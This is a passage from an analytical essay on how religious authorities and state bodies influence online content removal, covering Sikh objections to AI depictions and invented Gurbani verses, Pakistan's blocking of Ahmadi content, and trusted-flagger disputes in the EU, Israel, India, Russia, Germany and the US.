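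A platform that wanted to defer to Sikh doctrine in May 2025 would have had to choose between versions of it. The Akal Takht tried to end the uncertainty on 28 December 2025. According to Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025), five senior priests banned the use of AI, animation or cinematic imitation to portray the gurus, their families, Sikh warriors, martyrs and sacred ceremonies. They also barred anyone from making a film related to Sikh history without the SGPC's prior approval, and told the SGPC to inform the big production houses.

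The order goes well beyond the objection to Rathee's video. A documentary maker who used AI to animate an eighteenth-century battle would need a religious body's permission even if no guru appeared. The order has no force in Indian law by itself, but filmmakers evidently care about it. In November 2026 the Akal Takht publicly denied social media claims that it had approved a forthcoming film by the businessman Raj Kundra, Punjabi Jagran reported. It had given Kundra the SGPC's earlier resolutions on films to bear in mind.

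Five months earlier, Gargaj had given the Punjab government ten days to close the social media offices of its ruling party, the AAP, which he accused of running a campaign against the Akal Takht, according to *Top Sikh clergy gives Punjab govt 10 days* (Bajwa, 2026). He had recently condemned the party's chief minister over a video whose authenticity was in dispute. The campaign may have been as dishonest as he believed. But a body that starts by protecting the gurus from depiction can end up asking for protection from its own critics, and a platform or regulator would have to tell the two requests apart.

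Officials do not automatically act on such requests. At the December 2025 meeting, the priests said the Punjab police had failed to act on formal complaints in more than 25 cases, some about sacrilege and others about fake SGPC accounts. Judging the fake accounts requires no theology, because impersonation breaks the rules of every large platform and the SGPC can reliably identify its own accounts.

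### Invented scripture

Sikh bodies have a stronger complaint against chatbots than against Rathee. In July 2025 the SGPC emailed the companies behind more than a dozen AI tools, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Midjourney, to object to distorted versions of Gurbani, the Sikh sacred verses. *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism* (Moudgil, 2025) also reports an appeal to India's home minister for a policy on the problem.

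Harmeet Shah Singh, a journalist who works for the charity United Sikhs in Britain, later tested an app branded as a Sikh version of GPT. It produced supposed Gurbani verses that appear in no Sikh source, according to NewsDrum's *As India prepares for AI summit, Sikhs take lead*. Asia Samachar's *‘Sikh GPT’ raises alarm after inaccuracies found in Gurbani content* reports that United Sikhs asked the Akal Takht to review such tools, set guidelines and, if necessary, make the people behind them explain themselves.

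Here a religious body's claim that a verse is false is easy to verify. The standard edition of the Guru Granth Sahib, the main Sikh scripture, has 1,430 pages, and a line is either in it or not. Sikhs who disagree about animated films would agree on the answer, as would scholars of any faith. Still, a false verse is not usually illegal, and deleting one post would not stop the chatbot from generating another. Singh wants AI companies to train their models on the real text. Developers could also make the model look verses up instead of composing them, which would help every user who asks for one.

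The SGPC's response mixes correction with punishment. On 13 October 2025 its executive approved an expert panel on AI, whose tasks include suggesting how to monitor platforms and deal firmly with violations, according to The Pioneer's *SGPC sets up panel to shield Sikhi from AI*. The Tribune's *SGPC digital task force to check AI content* reports that Dhami announced at the same time that anyone creating or sharing videos that "disrespect" Gurbani, Sikh history, religious symbols or temples would face strict legal action. The panel, which includes university teachers and the SGPC's own computer staff, first met in February 2026. It was to report to Dhami, who would have to approve any further step. Its members are well qualified to say that a verse is false, but whether a video is disrespectful is a much more contestable judgment, and computer science doesn't help with it.

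### Pakistan's referral system

Rathee's video, the invented verses and the December 2025 order all concern AI-made content. The Pakistani cases below concern ordinary websites, apps, books and videos, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy. They are still worth studying because the Pakistani state blocks pages in response to religious objections, which no Sikh body can do by itself.

Ahmadis, members of a movement that Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded in 1889, are the people most exposed. They regard themselves as Muslims, but most other Muslims reject their belief that Ahmad was a prophet subordinate to Muhammad. A 1974 constitutional amendment made them non-Muslims in Pakistani law, and the penal code forbids them to call themselves Muslims or to preach. The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 lets the telecommunications regulator, the PTA, order the removal or blocking of unlawful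 content. On a Pakistani reading, that includes an Ahmadi web page that begins "We are Muslims".

A government ministry does much of the flagging. Since 2015 the Ministry of Religious Affairs and Interfaith Harmony has given the PTA expert opinions on objectionable content and sent it links to block through an online portal, according to the ministry's *Web Evaluation Cell*. A committee analyses sensitive items. Its members represent Muslim schools of thought, universities, the PTA, the federal police and the Council of Islamic Ideology, a constitutional body that advises on Islamic law.

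By 19 January 2026 the ministry had reported 75,865 links in all. It breaks down the 22,012 most recent, which go back to September 2023:

| Ministry's category | Links reported |
|---|---|
| Pornography and obscene content | 7,297 |
| Blasphemy | 4,959 |
| Defiling the Quran | 3,213 |
| Anti-Islamic | 2,532 |
| "Qadiani" | 1,680 |
| Against decency and morality | 1,050 |
| Hate speech | 490 |
| All others | 791 |

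"Qadiani" is a name for Ahmadis that they consider derogatory. It is the only category named after a religious community, and the ministry filed more than three times as many links under it as under hate speech. A post is filed there because of who wrote it or what they believe, and almost certainly not because of what it does to anyone.

The ministry marks 16,542 of the links as processed, which may or may not mean blocked. According to Dawn's *Ministry wants PTA to block offensive content on internet*, the ministry complained in a letter to the PTA, the regulator, that the effects of its measures against adult and blasphemous content are not visible. The ministry therefore acts much like a flagger, while the PTA issues the orders. The ministry has no category for AI-made content, so an AI-generated cartoon of a prophet would presumably be filed under blasphemy, and outsiders cannot tell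 whether any of the 22,012 links led to AI-made content.

In January 2016, Pakistan's Punjab government banned Ahmadi books and periodicals on the advice of the Muttahida Ulema Board, a panel of clerics. According to an Ahmadi account, Persecution of Ahmadis' *Far-reaching Official bans on Ahmadiyya Press and Publications in Pakistan*, the board objected to a children's monthly that quoted the Quran and the sayings of Muhammad approvingly, saying that its extensive use of these extracts violated the constitution.

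A Lahore High Court judge later applied similar thinking to the internet. Dawn reported that the petitioner alleged Ahmadis and others had uploaded distorted copies of the Quran, and that the judge ordered that only websites registered with the PTA and certified by the official Quran Board could display the Quran and other Muslim religious books. Read literally, the order would also apply to a chatbot that quotes or translates the Quran for users in Pakistan.

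### Websites, apps and a search answer

In December 2020 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) sent notices to Google and Wikipedia. According to Dawn's *PTA issues notices to Google, Wikipedia for 'disseminating sacrilegious content'*, the PTA said it had been receiving complaints about an Ahmadi edition of the Quran on Google's app store and "misleading" search results for "present khalifa of Islam". The results had named Mirza Masroor Ahmad, whom Ahmadis recognise as caliph.

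Google removed the app from its Pakistani store within two days. In September 2018, it had received a PTA request to remove an earlier Ahmadi Quran app. It left that app up when the community asked it to, then removed it without warning in October 2019. These details come from Religion Unplugged's *Pakistan Encroaches On International Ahmadi Web Site Content*, which relies heavily on Amjad Mahmood Khan, a spokesman for the Ahmadi community. Khan also supplied screenshots suggesting that Google had dropped the search answer for users in the United States. He said that, as far as he knew, Twitter and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had refused similar requests. Sources close to the PTA told ProPakistani, a technology site, that clerics across the country had complained about Ahmadi apps made in the US, which Google and Apple were withdrawing in Pakistan.

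The search answer is the closest of these cases to AI. A chatbot asked who the caliph is has to give some answer, and a regulator could demand that the company change it. A company can block a single web page in one country, but if a developer changed the model itself, users everywhere might get the Pakistani government's answer without knowing that anyone had asked for it. The SGPC's emails to AI companies were an early request to change AI output, though the SGPC had no power to punish a refusal.

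The PTA also targeted websites abroad. On 24 December 2020 it gave the administrators of trueislam.com, the website of American Ahmadis, 24 hours to take the site down. It threatened them with a fine of about $3.1 million and prosecution for blasphemy, which can carry the death penalty. ICJ's *Pakistan* (2021), a joint statement by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists, condemned the notice. The PTA had blocked the site in Pakistan by late January 2021. Over that year it sent notices to 24 more Ahmadi websites, from Canada to Australia, and eventually blocked them too.

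This approach cut ordinary readers off from all of Wikipedia for several days in February 2023, when the PTA blocked the site over "sacrilegious content" without saying which pages it meant. The PTA told parliament in April 2026 that its monitoring system could now completely block encrypted websites, and that it had acted against more than 1.5 million illegal web addresses, according to The Express Tribune's *Crackdown intensifies on blasphemous content* (2026). The state needs less cooperation from platforms as its own blocking improves.

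### Expert advice or a verdict?

Pakistani courts have put one limit on clerical judgment. The national cybercrime agency was investigating Muhammad Ali Mirza, a cleric turned YouTuber, over a statement in a video. It asked the Council of Islamic Ideology for a scholarly opinion, and in 2025 the council labelled him a blasphemer. The agency added the opinion to its case file.

The Islamabad High Court declared the Council of Islamic Ideology's opinion "null and void". Under the constitution, the council advises the president, governors and legislatures, so it had no authority to rule on one man's guilt for an investigating agency. Doing so while his case was pending also violated his right to a fair trial. Dawn's *Council of Islamic Ideology has no authority to rule on criminal liability* (2026) adds that investigators may still consult independent scholars for their own understanding.

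Platforms could make the same distinction. A religious scholar can usefully explain what a phrase means, which passage it alludes to and why believers find it insulting. But a platform that treats the scholar's view that the post is blasphemous as a finding of illegality repeats the agency's mistake, with no court to correct it.

The ruling protects people from only one kind of error. Police arrested another YouTuber, Rehan Tariq, in July 2026 under blasphemy and cybercrime laws after he aired a podcast with a religious scholar, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *YouTuber Rehan Tariq arrested over controversial podcast* (2026). Neither his case nor the Mirza case was about Ahmadi websites. Clerics and broadcasters who talk about Islam can become targets too.

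A clerical opinion that words are blasphemous also cannot show that the accused said them. In December 2025 a bench of the Lahore High Court acquitted six people whom a lower court had sentenced to life imprisonment or death for digital blasphemy. The bench commented on the growing use of fabricated or unverified digital material to implicate people. IANS's *Pakistan* mentions doctored screenshots and videos but does not attribute them to AI. Image generators and voice cloning would make such forgeries easier to produce. If a panel of theologians were asked to judge a recording of a cloned voice, it could correctly find the words blasphemous and still help to convict an innocent person.

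### Does deferring to religious authorities prevent violence?

The main argument for giving religious authorities a say is that they can help prevent violence. Religious insults can get people killed, and a platform in California may not recognise one until a crowd has gathered. A respected authority can see the danger early, offer angry believers an alternative to rioting, and tell them when the matter is closed. Rathee's video fits this argument fairly well, since he withdrew it within a day, although nobody knows whether anything worse would have happened if he had left it up.

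Clerics can restrain extremists as well as minorities. Punjab's Ulema Board has recommended banning material by leaders of Tehreek-e-Labbaik Pakistan, a hardline party that campaigns against blasphemy, and the manifesto of a banned sectarian group. But the same decision covered a book by the founder of the Ahmadi movement, according to Pakistan Today's *MUB recommends ban on books authored by Labbaik, Ahmadi leaders*. The board treated both incitement and minority theology as hateful content.

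The reply to the prevention argument is that doctrine makes some people offenders by definition. Rathee could have told the guru's story without showing the guru's face, and would have lost only some pictures. An Ahmadi would have to stop describing their own religion, because the offence is saying that Ahmadis are Muslims. Any rule that requires content to be doctrinally correct will treat the smaller sect's prayers as a violation, however politely its members behave and however wise the clerics who apply it.

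The evidence on violence also supports the reply. Pakistan's official National Commission for Human Rights reviewed incidents against Ahmadis from September 2023 to December 2025 in *The Ahmadiyya Community in Pakistan* (2026). It found that clerics or activists from one organisation, which the government has since banned, repeatedly complained about Ahmadi minarets, gravestones or prayer meetings, and that police or local officials then often restricted the Ahmadis to avoid a confrontation. In several districts, police demolished minarets at night without written orders.

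Attacks continued despite the concessions. The commission recorded targeted shootings in March, June, July and December 2024. In April 2025 a demonstration in Karachi led by the same organisation ended in the lynching of an Ahmadi man, Laeeq Cheema, and four large mob attacks on places of worship followed between July and October. The commission concluded that the authorities had frequently put "containment of agitation over protection of rights".

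The government banned the organisation in October 2025. Ahmadi representatives then reported only one religious attack in November and December, on an individual in late December. Two months is a short period, and the police had also begun to bring terrorism charges against attackers, so the ban may not be the only reason for the lull. Nor can anyone know how many attacks the earlier restrictions prevented. Still, the timing suggests that acting against the organisers of the violence did more to prevent attacks than restricting their targets.

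These disputes were over buildings and graves, so they are a distant analogy for an AI-made video, but the same incentive applies. If officials or platforms remove lawful content whenever a crowd threatens trouble, organisers learn that threats work, and generative AI can keep producing images for them to object to.

### Singapore's multi-faith council

Singapore gives religious leaders a formal advisory role without making any one faith's doctrine the test. Under the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act of 1990, the home affairs minister can issue a restraining order against someone who stirs up hostility between religious groups or promotes a political cause under the guise of religion. Under a 2019 amendment, an order can take effect immediately and require the person to remove online posts. The minister must refer each order to the Presidential Council for Religious Harmony, which advises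 the president on whether to confirm, change or cancel it. At least two-thirds of the council's members represent the country's major religions.

This system differs from Pakistan's in three ways, and the legal test matters most. The minister has to show a threat to relations between groups, and a Muslim or Buddhist preacher who is only wrong about doctrine does not pose one. A cleric on the council who wanted to suppress a rival faith would have to persuade that faith's representatives. The council also reviews decisions the minister has already made, whereas Pakistan's religious affairs ministry supplies the complaints.

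The council offers only an analogy for judging AI-generated content. The Act applies to what a person does, whatever tools they use, so a preacher who spread an AI-made video to stir up hatred of Hindus could receive an order. There is almost no record of how the council would act, because the government had never issued a restraining order when parliament amended the Act in 2019. The threat of an order may be enough to deter people, or officials may prefer private warnings, which the council does not review.

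The safeguards are also weaker than the membership rules suggest. The government has a large say in who sits on the council, and courts cannot review orders made under the Act. The council represents the major religions, so a small or unpopular group may have no representative. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, have no vote. Singapore deregistered them in 1972, largely because their members refuse military service, and it bans their literature under other laws.

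## Can governments censor through flaggers, or punish them?

A government can order a platform to remove a post, as Pakistan's telecommunications regulator does, or it can ask. An order cites a law, and the person who wrote the post can usually challenge the order in court. A request leaves the decision to the platform, so there may be no official act for a court to review. Legal scholars call it censorship by proxy when a state gets lawful speech removed by request.

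Suppose a bystander films a border guard hitting a migrant and posts the clip. A court would have no grounds to order its removal, but an interior ministry official could report it to the platform as graphic violence, which the platform's rules restrict, or claim that it is an AI fake. If a reviewer agrees, the bystander gets a message that cites the platform's rules and may not mention the ministry.

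The European Convention on Human Rights lets a public authority restrict speech only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. A removal order must pass that test, but it is much less clear that a request must, because the platform is free to refuse.

Sekwenz and colleagues summarise a constitutional analysis by the legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof, who argues that giving trusted flaggers a legal status can heighten concerns about free expression and the rule of law, especially when a public authority holds that status. The authority's notices then get priority and a regulator's endorsement without the checks that apply to an order. Van de Kerkhof wants stronger requirements of legality and proportionality, and clearer limits on flagging by the state. He also sees gaps in what users learn when a trusted flagger's report goes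 through a platform's usual procedures.

Public bodies can still have good reason to flag content. The financial supervisors that already have trusted flagger status know best which firms are licensed, and a fraudulent advert is illegal whoever reports it. The risk of censorship grows when an authority has a political interest in what people say and can retaliate against a platform that rejects its flags.

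### Frontex and paragraph 31

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new mandate for Frontex, the EU's border agency. Most of it concerns deportations, but it would also create an Online Monitoring and Response Centre inside the agency. According to Jahangir, the centre would monitor public posts, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content under Article 9 of the DSA or hand over information about a user under Article 10.

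The Commission says the centre is necessary because smuggling networks use social media to organise crossings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, cites a Politico report that social media played a central role when thousands of migrants crossed into the Spanish exclave of Ceuta within a few hours in July. Even Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament who opposes the plan, accepts that removing smugglers' adverts is legitimate.

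Benifei objects to the breadth of the mandate. The centre would monitor content about unauthorised crossings, smuggling, cross-border crime and violence at borders. It would also monitor disinformation and other threats the Commission calls "hybrid". Much disinformation is lawful. For example, an AI-made video of guards beating migrants might be false and damaging but still legal. Frontex could monitor such a video and report it under the platform's own rules, but not as a trusted flagger.

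The monitoring also raises privacy questions. In EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre*, the Protect Not Surveil coalition explains that the data would feed the risk analysis that guides where border forces go. The EU's data protection supervisor banned similar monitoring by the EU's asylum agency in 2019, and Frontex dropped a tender for such work that year after criticism. The coalition also fears that migrants would lose access to legal help and could not share their stories. It says Frontex would gain "extrajudicial powers to police the internet". That overstates Frontex's legal power, since a platform may reject any notice, but it would be a fair description if platforms stopped rejecting Frontex's notices.

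Paragraph 31 of the Commission's draft guidelines on trusted flaggers addresses this risk. It asks national regulators to make sure that authorities with the power to issue removal orders do not "commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". Only authorities without that power, or departments that have real autonomy and cannot issue orders, should be eligible. As an example of good practice, the Commission describes a regulator that rejects a market surveillance authority's application because the authority can order removals, and a platform might not know whether a message from it was a notice or an order.

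In mid-November, 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the proposed powers (EFF, *Civil Society Letter Urges Commission to Withdraw Proposal Giving Frontex Powers*, 2026). They predicted that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders", and doubted that national authorities would be independent enough when an EU agency asked them for an order. They also asked how users would find out what had happened and seek redress. *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) calls the plan "extraordinarily improper" and cites criticism that Frontex has failed to protect people at the EU's borders.

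Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the proposal "goes against the Commission's own draft guidelines". Read literally, paragraph 31 may not conflict with the proposal, because it concerns bodies that can issue orders, and Frontex could only ask a national authority to issue one. Many flaggers can do something similar. For example, the French hotline Point de Contact alerts the police before it contacts a host, and nobody calls it an arm of the state for doing so.

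The paragraph's purpose fits Frontex much better than its wording does. A platform's lawyer who receives a Frontex notice will know that the agency can take a refusal to a national authority and can ask that authority to demand the user's details. National border forces also depend on Frontex for officers and money, so a request from the agency carries more weight than one from a charity. The platform may find it easier to comply than to refuse.

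According to Jahangir, the Commission replies that its proposal respects the distinction between notices and orders. Stanciuc reports that the Commission's press material said Frontex would act as a trusted flagger, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later clarified that Frontex would have to apply for that status. She expected regulators to approve the application because of the agency's "special expertise".

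That prediction is awkward because an independent national regulator makes the decision. Frontex is based in Warsaw, so it would presumably apply in Poland, which had no trusted flaggers on the spring 2026 list. Frontex would easily meet the DSA's independence condition, which only requires independence from platforms, but the regulator would have to ask whether an agency whose job is to reduce irregular migration can be objective about posts that criticise it.

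Frontex has not yet flagged anything as a trusted flagger, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation, so critics of the plan are predicting how platforms will behave. There is evidence from other countries about how platforms respond to government requests.

### Israel's Cyber Unit and Palestinian posts

The Cyber Unit of Israel's State Attorney's Office reports posts to platforms, often for breaking the platforms' own rules. Two rights groups, Adalah and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, asked the Supreme Court to stop this, arguing that no law authorised it. The court dismissed their petition in April 2021, partly on the grounds that the platforms decide for themselves what to do with the reports, though it suggested that the legislature regulate the practice. The ruling shows how hard it is to challenge censorship by proxy, because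 the platforms' discretion, which makes the requests informal, also shields them from review.

A month later, fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas. A Facebook user in Egypt shared a news post from Al Jazeera's verified page that reported a threat by Hamas's armed wing, adding only the Arabic equivalent of "Ooh". Facebook removed the user's post under its rules on dangerous organisations and restored it after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board asked whether Israel had made official or unofficial requests to remove content about the conflict. Facebook said it had received no valid legal request about this user's post and declined to provide the other information requested.

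The Board's September 2021 decision shows that even Meta's own review body could not find out how many posts the company had removed at a government's request. It doesn't show that Israel caused the removal. The Board recommended that Meta publish its process for handling all government requests, and report separately how many removals under its own rules began with a government request.

The Board also asked for an independent review of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, which the consultancy BSR carried out and published in September 2022. BSR concluded that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, among other rights. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. It had also been slower to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules, partly because it had no tool for detecting hostile speech in Hebrew.

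BSR found no intentional bias, and one of its examples did not involve a government request. A contractor's employee had blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included an armed group called the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. Someone who knew the mosque could have quickly corrected the mistake. Palestinians lost lawful posts for several reasons, and BSR's evidence does not show that Israeli pressure caused all of the losses.

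Official requests grew sharply after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. By mid-November the Cyber Unit had sent platforms about 9,500 requests, roughly 60% of them to Meta, and the platforms had complied with 94%, according to figures that Human Rights Watch cites. Many requests probably concerned footage of the massacre or praise for Hamas, which Meta's rules forbid. Like any removal rate, the 94% could reflect careful selection by the unit or obedience by the platforms.

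### India's portal and its volunteers

India has made official takedown requests almost as hard to refuse as orders. Under section 79 of its Information Technology Act, a platform can lose its immunity for what users post if it fails to remove unlawful content after the government notifies it. In October 2024 the home ministry launched Sahyog, a portal through which officials and police send these notices.

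India already had a formal procedure for blocking content, under section 69A of the same Act. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2015, partly because officials must record their reasons and a committee reviews them. Notices under section 79 had no equivalent checks. After a fatal crush at New Delhi's railway station in February 2025, the railway ministry used section 79 to tell X to remove 285 links to posts about the crush. The ministry runs the railway, so it was deciding whether videos that embarrassed it should be removed.

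X sued, calling Sahyog a censorship portal. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case. It held that the constitutional right to free speech belongs to Indian citizens, so a foreign company could not rely on it. The court also defended the portal as a public good. X said it would appeal. The ruling leaves a gap because the citizens who have the right did not receive the notices, and users may not know that an official asked for their posts to be removed.

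The government tightened the procedure a month later. Since November 2025, only senior officials can issue these notices, they must give reasons, and a more senior official reviews the notices monthly. This is a real improvement, but the reviewer works for the same government, and the later three-hour deadline leaves platforms little time to question the reasons.

The home ministry's cybercrime centre also recruits volunteers from the public, including "unlawful content flaggers", who report child abuse material and posts that supposedly threaten India's sovereignty, public order or communal harmony. When the scheme started in 2021, the centre did not require these volunteers to be verified first. Somebody hostile to Muslims or Christians could use the scheme to report a sermon as a threat to communal harmony, and the preacher would have no way of knowing who had complained. The government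 publishes too little about the volunteers' reports to show whether this has happened.

### Russia's Safe Internet League

Russia's Safe Internet League looks more like a civil society group. Konstantin Malofeev, a businessman who finances Orthodox Christian causes, backed its founding in 2011. The League organised volunteer "cyber squads" to search for illegal content and supported the 2012 law that created Russia's register of blocked websites. Its head, Yekaterina Mizulina, is the daughter of a senator known for laws on "traditional values".

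The League can't block a website or prosecute anybody, but it complains to police, prosecutors and the communications regulator, which can. In early 2023, the rapper Instasamka lost a series of concerts after a campaign against her songs involving Mizulina and parents' groups. She then met Mizulina and promised to change her material, though no court had found the songs illegal by then. Mizulina seemed able to trigger or prevent state action, so the rapper negotiated with her.

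Russia is an extreme case, since its courts and prosecutors do not check the government. But the League is legally a private organisation with no coercive power, like an ordinary hotline, which shows that you can tell little about a body's independence from its legal form.

### Are German NGOs the censors?

In Germany, by contrast, critics say that private organisations restrict speech with the state's approval. REspect!, a reporting centre run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg, became the country's first trusted flagger in October 2024. It also reports suspected crimes to the federal police and receives public money.

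The regulator's announcement of the award made the argument worse. Its president, Klaus Müller, said platforms could now remove illegal content, hate and fake news very quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles. But much hate and most false news are legal in Germany, so trusted flaggers have no remit over them. After an outcry, in which the liberal politician Wolfgang Kubicki accused the regulator of turning into a censorship office, the agency changed the text to refer only to illegal hate and illegal fake news. The critics were right about the error, but the regulator had made it, not the flagger.

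REspect! then faced a campaign of hatred, ridicule and defamation, heise online reports. The German trusted flaggers for online retail and consumer protection attracted little controversy, although they have the same legal privilege. Critics evidently object to the subject matter, since reporting a fake shop rarely looks like taking sides.

HateAid, the Berlin victim-support group, received trusted flagger status in June 2025. It and other European NGOs had already warned in *Trusted flaggers raise a red flag* that their cooperation with national regulators could look like "state interference" and compromise the whole process. They wanted the Commission to award the status instead, but after Virkkunen's prediction about Frontex, that no longer looks like much protection against political influence.

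HateAid's critics point to its public funding and its political commitments. HateAid answers that it reports illegal content, that the platforms decide, and that courts have the last word. Its willingness to go to court supports the last point. It funded the Green politician Renate Künast's legal effort to find out who had posted sexual insults about her on Facebook. Berlin courts treated many of the insults as lawful opinion. The Federal Constitutional Court set their decisions aside in December 2021 because they had not properly weighed Künast's rights against the posters' freedom of expression.

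The platforms don't automatically accept HateAid's reports either. In the test that Das NETTZ cites, they initially rejected more than half of them. No German court appears to have found that REspect! or HateAid got a lawful post removed, but this is limited reassurance, because the post's author would have to learn who reported it before bringing such a case.

### The American campaign against flaggers

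The most detailed accusations that governments censor through flaggers come from the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee. Its first target was an American group, the Election Integrity Partnership, led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington. In a November 2023 staff report, the majority accused the group of helping the government censor Americans during the 2020 election.

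The partnership had reported posts to platforms and had received some of its tips from a federally funded centre for election officials. The researchers replied that they made their own assessments and that the platforms made their own decisions. By the partnership's count, platforms acted on about 35% of the web addresses it reported, mostly by adding labels, and removed 13%, so they did not treat its reports as binding. But a user whose post received a label would not have known about the federal link. Stanford scaled back its research group in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands for documents.

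The committee turned to Europe in July 2025 with a staff report that described the DSA as a foreign censorship threat. The staff objected that governments approve the trusted flaggers and that some take public money. Their best-known example came from a Commission workshop for platforms, where an exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The sample post also showed a woman in a hijab with a caption that called her a terrorist in disguise, which makes the classification more understandable. Even so, a post like that might well be lawful in several member states, and using it as a teaching example made the Commission easier to criticize.

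A second report in February 2026 argued that European officials had spent a decade pressing platforms to tighten their global rules. This argument is stronger than the one about trusted flaggers, because global rule changes affect Americans, whereas trusted flaggers can only cite European law and send a tiny share of the notices.

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA; the heads of two organisations that research online hate and disinformation; and HateAid's two leaders, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censorship. A senior State Department official cited HateAid's trusted flagger status as part of the case against it.

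Von Hodenberg and Ballon called the ban an act of repression by a government trying to silence its critics, and said it would not intimidate them. The German government protested. *Open Letter Breton Sanctions*, which the Czech Pirate Party published, urged the EU to activate or expand its instruments against foreign coercion, including blocking measures.

Imran Ahmed, one of the five, leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives in the United States as a permanent resident. Within days, on 25 December, a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Von Hodenberg and Ballon live in Germany, and foreigners abroad have very few ways to challenge an entry ban in an American court.

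HateAid can keep flagging without visiting the United States, so the entry ban may matter more to organisations that have not yet applied for trusted flagger status. A small Muslim or Sikh association whose members have relatives, donors or partners in America would have to consider whether the status is worth the risk of losing access to them. The State Department did not have to show that HateAid had got any particular lawful post removed to impose the ban.

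### When does asking become coercion?

American courts have dealt with this question since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. Rhode Island had set up a commission "to encourage morality in youth", which could not ban books. It wrote to distributors that it considered certain titles objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court held that this informal system violated the Constitution, because the distributor had not really been free to ignore the notices.

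The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that she offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress views they dislike. Vullo's regulatory power over the insurers was central to the case. In July 2025 an appeals court decided that she was immune from the claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

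*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided a month after *Vullo*, involved conduct closer to flagging. Two states and five social media users sued over contacts between federal officials and platforms about COVID-19 and elections. Lower courts found that some officials had probably gone beyond persuasion to coercion. The Supreme Court threw out the case six to three without deciding that question, because the users had not linked particular restrictions on their posts to particular officials, and the platforms had started to restrict similar content before many of the contacts.

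The facts remain in dispute. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the House committee that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been Meta's own. Such cases are hard to win because a government can press a platform that still makes its own decisions.

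On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to stop unconstitutional censorship. In October his attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. She also said that Facebook had taken down a group about immigration agents in Chicago after the department contacted it. The app's developer sued in December. Bondi publicly claimed credit for specific removals, evidence that the users in *Murthy* lacked. Her statements are also hard to reconcile with entry bans that punish Europeans for pressing American platforms to remove content.

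A user in the EU has somewhat better evidence than the users in *Murthy* had, because the platform should disclose in its statement of reasons that a notice prompted the removal. The platform usually won't name the sender, though, and a user who doesn't know that a government sent the notice still can't show a court that the state was involved.

### Telling a flagger from an instrument of the state

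Money and legal form are poor guides. Public funds support REspect! and the Elie Wiesel Institute in Romania, and neither can do much to a platform that turns it down. The Safe Internet League is formally private. The consequences of a refusal are more revealing:

| Body | Who chooses what to report | What a platform risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| HateAid, REspect! | Its own staff | Liability if the content is plainly illegal |
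| Frontex, as proposed | An EU agency | The same, plus an agency request for a binding order |
| Israel's Cyber Unit | State prosecutors | No direct penalty, but a dispute with a government |
| India's Sahyog | Officials and police | Loss of immunity for the post |
| Safe Internet League | Its own staff, with close official ties | Action by the regulator or prosecutors |

A body near the top of the table can still be biased, and a public authority can send accurate notices. But a platform can reject a mistaken notice from HateAid with few consequences. Rejecting one from an Indian police officer puts the platform's immunity at risk if it has misread Indian law, and it has three hours to decide.

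How often a platform actually refuses notices is therefore good evidence, provided that outsiders can see what it refused. X rejected many of Point de Contact's notices, so it clearly did not treat the hotline as the state. If a platform accepted nearly everything from Frontex, including notices about doubtful posts that it would reject from a charity, the 28 organisations' prediction would have come true.

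An independent flagger should sometimes report content that helps the government, such as an AI-made video in which a minister's supporters incite hatred of a minority. One that reports only the government's critics may be acting for it even without instructions. A body that a government funds, licenses and can dissolve has reason to be careful about whom it reports, as does one whose leaders a foreign government can punish. The US entry bans on HateAid's leaders could discourage other flaggers from reporting some American posts, although they do not make HateAid itself an instrument of the US government.

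## Which safeguards would protect minorities?

Flagging can fail a minority in two ways. A platform may remove the minority's lawful posts because an influential body complained about them, or leave up threats and slurs against it because no influential body complained. Some safeguards against wrongful removal make it more likely that threats and slurs stay up, so each safeguard has to be checked against both failures.

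### Offences, never doctrine

One option is to limit priority notices to a fixed list of offences, such as fraud, threats and incitement. A church could not then use its channel against a breakaway preacher, and a ministry could not report a page for being Ahmadi. Trusted flagger status already works roughly like this, because it covers only illegal content in approved areas. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that it stays within its mandate even when people contact it about other content.

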